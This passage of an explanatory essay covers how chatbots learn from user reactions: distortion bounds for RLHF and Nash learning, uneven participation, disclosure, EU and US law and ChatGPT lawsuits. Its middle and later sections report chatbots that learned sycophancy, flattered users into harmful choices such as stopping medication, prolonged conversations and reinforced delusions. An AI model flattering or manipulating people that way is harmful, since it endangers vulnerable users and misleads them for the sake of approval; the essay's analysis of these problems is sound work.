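(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

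When β is 10, this is about 5, so for some populations any method might deliver only a fifth of the possible benefit, even with unlimited data.

The method in *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this limit. It trains a model without a reward, so that no alternative would beat it on average in comparisons. In the deposit example, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model would choose A, which beats both rivals. If majority preferences formed a cycle, it would vary its answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends the voting rule behind this method, partly because a Borda count can overrule a majority.

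According to Gölz and colleagues, standard RLHF can do much worse because of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. They describe a case with three answers, which we can call popular, tolerable and niche. Most people love the popular answer, like the tolerable one a little and get nothing from the niche one, while a tiny minority wants only the niche one. Nearly all the comparisons involve the popular answer, which almost always wins. The tolerable answer wins only when the majority occasionally makes an odd choice, and the niche answer's few fans give it slightly more wins than that, so it gets a higher reward than the tolerable one. The starting model almost never writes the popular answer, and the penalty prevents training from changing this, so training moves the model towards the niche answer. In such cases, the distortion grows exponentially with β.

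In a later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Haghtalab, defend RLHF. They show that, if training keeps rewards within fixed limits, the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model writes. The table uses M for the logarithm of the largest ratio of an answer's frequency in the comparisons to its frequency in the starting model's output. If that ratio is 1,000, M is about 6.9.

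| Method and conditions | How the worst-case distortion grows with β |
|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least β/2 |
| Nash learning, with or without a penalty | β/2 |
| RLHF without a penalty | At least β, at most in proportion to β² |
| RLHF with a penalty and an extreme mismatch | Exponentially |
| RLHF with a penalty of typical strength and limited rewards | Roughly in proportion to β × M |
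| The same, with no mismatch | In proportion to β |

The two papers are compatible, since the damaging example needs an answer that dominates the comparisons but that the starting model hardly ever writes. They differ in how much weight they give such cases, and a proof can't show how often they occur. Deployment feedback has an advantage because people react to what the model writes. But training only on answers that drew a reaction could again make the rated answers differ from what the model usually writes. At Meta, for example, hearts were unusually common on goodbyes.

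These are also limits for the worst possible population, and the college example, at 1.25, is far below the limit of 5. Gölz and colleagues still see a practical concern in public rankings such as LM Arena, which OpenAI wanted to top. The site fits the same kind of model to visitors' choices and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, so its ranking may depend partly on which chatbots it pairs.

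A company could reduce the loss by learning more about each person. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can, under some conditions, reveal the mix of preferences in a population, which one comparison can't. A company could also give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that does this for groups the company has defined in advance, even if they overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group fell short of its best single option by a factor of 1.08 on average, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. In the college example, if the chatbot could identify the poorer students, it could tell them about the grant and give everyone else essay tips.

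### Who reacts

So far, everybody's opinion has counted equally. Suppose a chatbot has a million users. Of these, 900,000 react to 0.1 percent of the answers they see, and 100,000 react to 5 percent. If each user sees 1,000 answers, the first group supplies 900,000 reactions and the second supplies 5 million. A tenth of the users therefore supply 85 percent of the reactions, and each of them counts as much as 50 of the others.

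This matters if the two groups want different things. Suppose that 80 percent of the frequent reactors like emojis in answers but only 20 percent of the others do. Among all users, 26 percent like emojis, but those users supply 71 percent of the reactions. Collecting ten times as many reactions from the same people would not help, because the share would still be 71 percent.

Chatbot companies don't publish the figures that would show how realistic this is, but other evidence supports it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined about 36,000 turns of conversation between 372 developers at Google and the company's coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to only 0.6 percent of the turns, and these ratings appeared in about 2 percent of the conversations. Their follow-up messages expressed a feeling much more often, in about 8 percent of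 turns, but seven out of eight of those were negative. A company that learned from the messages would hear from more people, but mostly when they were annoyed.

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Daily users were somewhat more likely to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Of the 78 who had not given feedback in any of the three ways the interface offered, about a third hadn't known they could. The sample was not representative, and the researchers deliberately sought people who gave feedback, so the survey can't show how many users do.

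Social media provides clearer figures on how unequally people react. Pew Research Center data summarised by Adweek compared the tenth of American adults on Twitter who tweeted most with the rest. The typical member of that tenth liked 70 posts a month, while the typical member of the rest liked one. If everyone had been typical of their group, the most active tenth would have supplied 89 percent of the likes, close to the invented figure for the chatbot. In *Facebook Has a Superuser-Supremacy Problem*, Hindman, Lubin and Davis (2022) found a similar concentration. According to The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*, superusers accounted for most interactions and so determined much of what casual users saw.

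Uneven participation distorts a reward only where the preferences of people who react often differ from other people's. In a long survey about chatbots for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 81.4 percent of those who finished used chatbots daily, compared with 28.7 percent of those who gave up partway. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with ChatGPT, though only 20 of those who gave up had rated it.

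A company can reweight reactions to match its user population, much as Conitzer and colleagues proposed. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) does this for survey responses with a method called *raking*. But reweighting works only if the people who react are typical of their group. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) warns that satisfied and dissatisfied people click feedback buttons more often than people with neutral opinions, and that no feedback channel reaches a representative sample. Sharma and colleagues similarly worry that thumbs ratings of Claude may over-represent unusually good and unusually bad conversations.

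### Whether the total is a collective intention

When two people carry a sofa upstairs, each knows what they are doing together and intends to do part of it. Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down have no such shared aim, and most don't know they are jointly training a model, so the result isn't their collective intention in this sense.

The reactions alone don't determine which answer the users prefer as a group. In the deposit example, with the same opinions, the users "want" caveats if the company fits rewards to all comparisons, and a plain answer if it first replaces divided judgements with the majority's choice. This makes it hard for someone who thinks the users are the overseers to defend even the weaker claim that the total shows what the users want as a group, whether or not they intended it.

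Elections have the same problem, since a different voting system might have produced a different president, yet we still say that the voters chose this one. But voters know the rule before they vote, can argue with each other, and can change their minds at the next election or campaign for another voting system. The ChatGPT interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied did not even let people change a rating they had submitted. The problem therefore comes less from the mathematics than from the conditions under which people react, which a company could change.

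Some statements about what users want hold under any reasonable rule for combining their reactions. Everyone in the deposit example prefers an answer with caveats to a bare referral to a lawyer, and every way of counting described here ranks them in that order, though real reward models can make errors. When people share a standard, as when they all want a program to run, one reward can represent them well. If one user asks for shorter answers and the company applies the request only to that user, it doesn't need to aggregate anything. Changes over time can also be informative. If thumbs-downs suddenly double after an update while the same kinds of people keep reacting, something has probably got worse for them.

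When users disagree, a company can say that answers with caveats scored highest among the people who reacted, under the rule it used to add up their reactions. It claims too much if it says that its users prefer those answers.

### What outsiders would need to see

Cooper and Zafiroglu could not find out how many people gave feedback on ChatGPT or who they were. A company could publish both, along with the share of reactions that comes from its most active users. It could also state which signals it uses, how it weights them, how it chooses which answers people compare, how it handles near-duplicates, and whether it replaces divided judgements with the majority's choice.

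For a sample of questions on which people disagree, the company could publish, for each pair of answers, the share of people who preferred one to the other. The deposit example would need only three numbers, from which anyone could calculate the Borda scores and the majority winner. Separate figures for people who react often and people who react occasionally would let outsiders check the effect of uneven participation. Since real conversations are private, the company could use questions written for the purpose, as OpenAI did with its panels. Comparisons would still reveal little about how much people care, so the company would also have to ask some of them how much the answer matters to them.

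A company could reasonably keep some details confidential, because exact weights would help anyone who wanted to manipulate the model. An independent auditor could see them instead, recalculate the rewards with each user counting equally and then with majority choices, and publish how often the highest-scoring answer changes. The choice of rule would hardly matter in practice if the answer changed for 2 percent of questions, but the company would have to explain its choice if it changed for 30 percent.

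## Whom the law holds answerable

An independent auditor can see a company's weights only if the company agrees or the law requires it. So far, lawmakers in the European Union and plaintiffs in the United States have mainly tried to hold the company responsible, and have not tried to hold users responsible for what a model learned from their clicks. The European rules are detailed, but some of the most relevant do not apply yet. US courts are still considering the main questions.

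| EU law | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, meaning companies that develop them or sell them under their own name | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Has applied in full since February 2024 |

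### Human oversight and feedback loops in the AI Act

The AI Act has strict rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants, mark exams or help decide who gets social benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

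A person who clicks a thumbs-up at home needs none of these. The Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal purposes as "deployers", its term for users with legal duties. Article 14 concerns oversight of a system in use, so a recruiter who overrides a ranking has overseen that decision but not necessarily what the system learns from it.

Article 15 comes closer to addressing training. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of what the Act calls *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs affect the system's future inputs. Suppose a hiring tool learns from which applicants recruiters contact. If it puts men at the top and recruiters seldom scroll down, they will mostly contact men, and the next version may rank men higher still. The provider could weaken the loop by sometimes shuffling the list and giving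 more weight to the choices recruiters make from shuffled lists.

Providers also have to monitor their systems after release. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this should help them deal with risks from systems that continue to "learn". Under Article 43, a provider can describe planned changes when the system is first assessed, so that they won't require a new assessment. A company that trains on user reactions could easily say in advance how often it will retrain, but it would find it much harder to say what the system will learn.

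The law firm Cooley reports that the EU published an amendment to the Act on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Articles 14 and 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

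Even then, these articles won't cover most of the chatbots and coding agents that learn from users, because a general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it about their medicines. Article 5, however, has applied to them since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers techniques that have this effect even if it was not their objective, and according to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm.

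The ban might therefore cover a chatbot that had learned to pick out vulnerable users and encourage their harmful wishes, as the one in Williams's simulations did. The company could argue that nobody used the technique "purposefully", and the preamble makes some allowance for factors outside its control that it could not reasonably foresee. But the simulations have been public since 2024, so a company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would struggle to call this effect unforeseeable.

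### Ruth's stroke under the Product Liability Directive

Under product liability law, a person injured by a defective product can get compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 rules, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Suppose Ruth, who stopped taking her blood pressure tablets after a chatbot congratulated her on the idea, lives in the EU, and the company released the chatbot in January 2027.

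Software, including AI systems used over the internet, counts as a product under the new directive, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. In judging this, the court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

The company might argue that the chatbot was safe at first and picked up its flattery from users later. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product was released. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still supply updates has that control. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The law would therefore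 lead to almost the opposite result from the one Matthias reached for his learning lift, although a duty to pay compensation doesn't imply moral fault.

The company also couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the million people who clicked a thumbs-up, because a manufacturer's liability to the injured person doesn't shrink when a third party contributed to the damage. A court may reduce or refuse Ruth's compensation if she was partly at fault, perhaps because her doctor had warned her never to stop the tablets suddenly. But the company couldn't rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service, because a contract can't limit this liability to an injured person.

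A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Member states can restrict this defence. After OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025, a company could hardly use it for a model that flatters users. The defence might succeed for an effect that no existing test could have found, but a company's own failure to look would not excuse it.

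The weakest point in Ruth's case may be that the harm came from words. The preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The company could compare its chatbot's answer to that column. Ruth's lawyers could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's advice, whereas the company trained its software to win approval and that software produced the answer. Courts have not settled this under the new directive, which doesn't cover any products until next week.

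Ruth would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if she made a plausible case, a court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the weight it gave to thumbs-up ratings. If the company refused, the court would presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court could also presume a defect or causal link that Ruth had shown to be likely.

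The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It therefore excludes much of the harm that flattery can cause, such as a friendship that ended after bad advice or savings lost on a business plan that a chatbot had praised.

Continued learning can also change which rules apply. A chatbot released in November 2026 falls under the old rules, but according to the preamble, a substantial change counts as a new release, including one caused by continuous learning. A company that substantially modifies another company's model outside the original company's control, for example by training it on reactions from its own users, becomes the manufacturer of the modified model.

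### The Digital Services Act and recommender feeds

Companies have to explain more about feeds than about chatbots. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them. Article 38 also requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling.

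At least once a year, the largest platforms must assess the risks their recommenders and other systems create, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. They must take reasonable and effective measures against those risks, and independent auditors check whether they comply. If these rules had applied in 2018, Facebook would have had to tell European users that comments counted heavily, though probably not that a comment could be worth 30 likes. A regulator could also have reviewed Zuckerberg's condition that a safety change must not noticeably reduce "meaningful social interactions".

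These duties fit chatbots poorly. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and distributes it to the public, while a chatbot writes an answer for one person. A chatbot that searches the web may be similar enough to a search engine to fall under some of the same rules. But Article 27 applies to online platforms, so it gives ChatGPT's users no clear right to learn which reactions OpenAI rewards or how heavily.

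### What the lawsuits over ChatGPT allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger, and that the company was negligent. They are also suing Sam Altman personally, along with up to ten employees and ten investors whose names they don't yet know, accusing them of helping to release the model too early.

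The parents allege that OpenAI made users dependent on GPT-4o through its design, which included memory of personal details, human-like warmth, flattery and a tendency to prolong conversations. They also point to OpenAI's written guidelines, which from 2022 required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with rules under which the model should let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". The parents allege that OpenAI did this to keep people talking.

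They also allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, cut months of planned safety testing to one week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. They add that OpenAI seems to have tested the model almost entirely on single messages. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on that kind of test for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it on longer conversations.

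The wording of the rules and the test scores come from OpenAI's own documents, so they should be easier to establish than the motive. OpenAI may have meant well by an instruction to stay with a distressed person, whatever it led to. The parents also say that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, after OpenAI loosened its rules again in February. This fits their account, but it would also fit if Adam's condition was getting worse for other reasons.

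The case is less directly about training on thumbs-up ratings than it may appear. The parents quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update that it finished releasing on 25 April, two weeks after Adam's death. Earlier versions had reportedly learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, so users' reactions may still have played a part, but showing this would require evidence from inside OpenAI.

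OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it (Claims Journal, 2025). Both sides could be right about what the conversations contained, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and also encourage someone to keep confiding in it instead.

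On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', and recommended San Francisco as the place to hear them. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order did not decide whether any allegation was true.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe, and they cite ChatGPT's sycophancy as evidence that the company wanted to increase engagement and dependence. The practical advantage of a false advertising claim is that the states may not have to trace any answer back to a particular training signal, though they would have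 to show what OpenAI told the public and why it was misleading.

### The verdict on addictive design

Plaintiffs have had more success against social media companies. Earlier in 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the verdict at $6 million.

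Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict may therefore not stand. It came from a bellwether, a test case that helps the parties in many similar lawsuits judge what their own are worth, and it doesn't bind other juries. In August Meta also reached a settlement over teenagers' use of social media, but a settlement is not a court's finding that the company broke the law.

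The verdict still matters for models trained on engagement, because the jury held the companies responsible for a design that kept a young woman using their apps, even though they had not written the posts she saw and she had chosen to open the apps. The same reasoning could apply at least as easily to a chatbot whose developer trains it to bring people back, if a plaintiff can prove that the training caused harm.

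### Defences that point to the users

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies partly on Adam's conduct. The company attributes the harm at least in part to "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted by TechSpot), and says its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

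In California, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was the sole cause of the harm, meaning it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. This will be hard for OpenAI to show, since its own rules covered how the model should respond when users talked about suicide. A jury can still reduce the damages if it finds the user partly at fault. If it set the damages at $1 million and assigned the user 20 percent of the fault, the company would pay $800,000. The coordination order did not rule on any of this.

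The defence is weaker when the injured person was not the user. One federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Whatever Soelberg had agreed to in the terms of service, his mother had not misused anything. OpenAI argued that the case was too similar to one in state court, but a judge let it go ahead, Courthouse News reports. The ruling decided only whether the two cases could run at the same time. OpenAI has a different argument for crimes that users commit. In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, it says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

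Companies also argue that product liability law doesn't cover chatbots. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) describes a similar argument by the companion chatbot maker Character.AI, which also claimed that its chatbots' output was protected speech. If a court agreed that a chatbot was a service, plaintiffs would probably have to prove negligence. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most claims against Character.AI to proceed but didn't decide whether the output was speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the question open.

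Social media companies rely most on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a law of 1996 under which an online service isn't treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. American courts disagree about how far this protects a feed that has learned from its users:

- In the federal litigation over young people's addiction to social media, a judge dismissed some claims under Section 230 and the First Amendment and allowed others, as DLA Piper (2024) reports. The dismissed claims included an attack on the use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement.
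- In August 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against TikTok after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "challenge" that its feed had shown her. The court treated the feed's recommendations as TikTok's own speech, although other users had made the videos. It suggested that the result might have been different if she had searched for the video herself.
- In November 2025 a California judge again rejected the Section 230 defence and sent three cases to trial, as Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*.
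- In February 2026 another California judge tentatively did the same in the state's case against TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

A chatbot company would have more trouble with this defence. Under Section 230, anyone responsible even in part for creating information counts as its provider, and the company's model writes the answer. A court might treat words copied from the user's prompt differently. But people who clicked a thumbs-up under other answers supplied none of the words that Ruth read, so their clicks probably don't make them providers of the answer.

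The company could also blame the model, as Nissenbaum warned. Since January 2026, however, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable, or argue that another person was at fault. The second argument is unlikely to shift much blame onto the company's other users, because a jury would have to find that they did something wrong by clicking a thumbs-up on a friendly answer.

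### Records of training signals, and users' rights

A plaintiff who says that a reward caused harm needs to know what the reward was. Since August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to document how it trained the model, including what it designed the model to optimise for and where the data came from. Regulators can ask for these documents, but the public gets only a summary of the training content. The official template for that summary includes a question about whether the provider used data from people's interactions with the model. An outsider could therefore learn that a company had trained on its users' conversations, but not how much weight it gave to their approval.

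These rules also don't clearly require a company to keep a separate record of every signal and weight for each version it releases, which matters when it releases several a day. Without such a record, nobody could later retrain the version Ruth used, leaving out the thumbs, and compare the two. The new Product Liability Directive gives companies some reason to keep good records, since a court may presume a defect if they fail to disclose evidence. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a general summary of their training datasets, but the summary need not include weights.

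Users whose reactions went into the training have rights over their data, but few over what companies do with the resulting model. Under the EU's data protection law, they can ask for a copy of the ratings linked to their account, withdraw their consent or, in many cases, object to further use. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful, and there is no established way to remove one person's clicks from a finished model. Regulators have stronger remedies when a company used the data unlawfully from the start. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

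Users have begun to sue over their conversations as well. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two people allege that outside companies reviewed millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. In one of the October cases, a mother and her two children accuse OpenAI of improperly acquiring children's data. Both cases concern how OpenAI obtained or shared information. If users had agreed to everything and then found that their thumbs-ups had helped make a chatbot more flattering, they would have no obvious claim to have those ratings counted differently.
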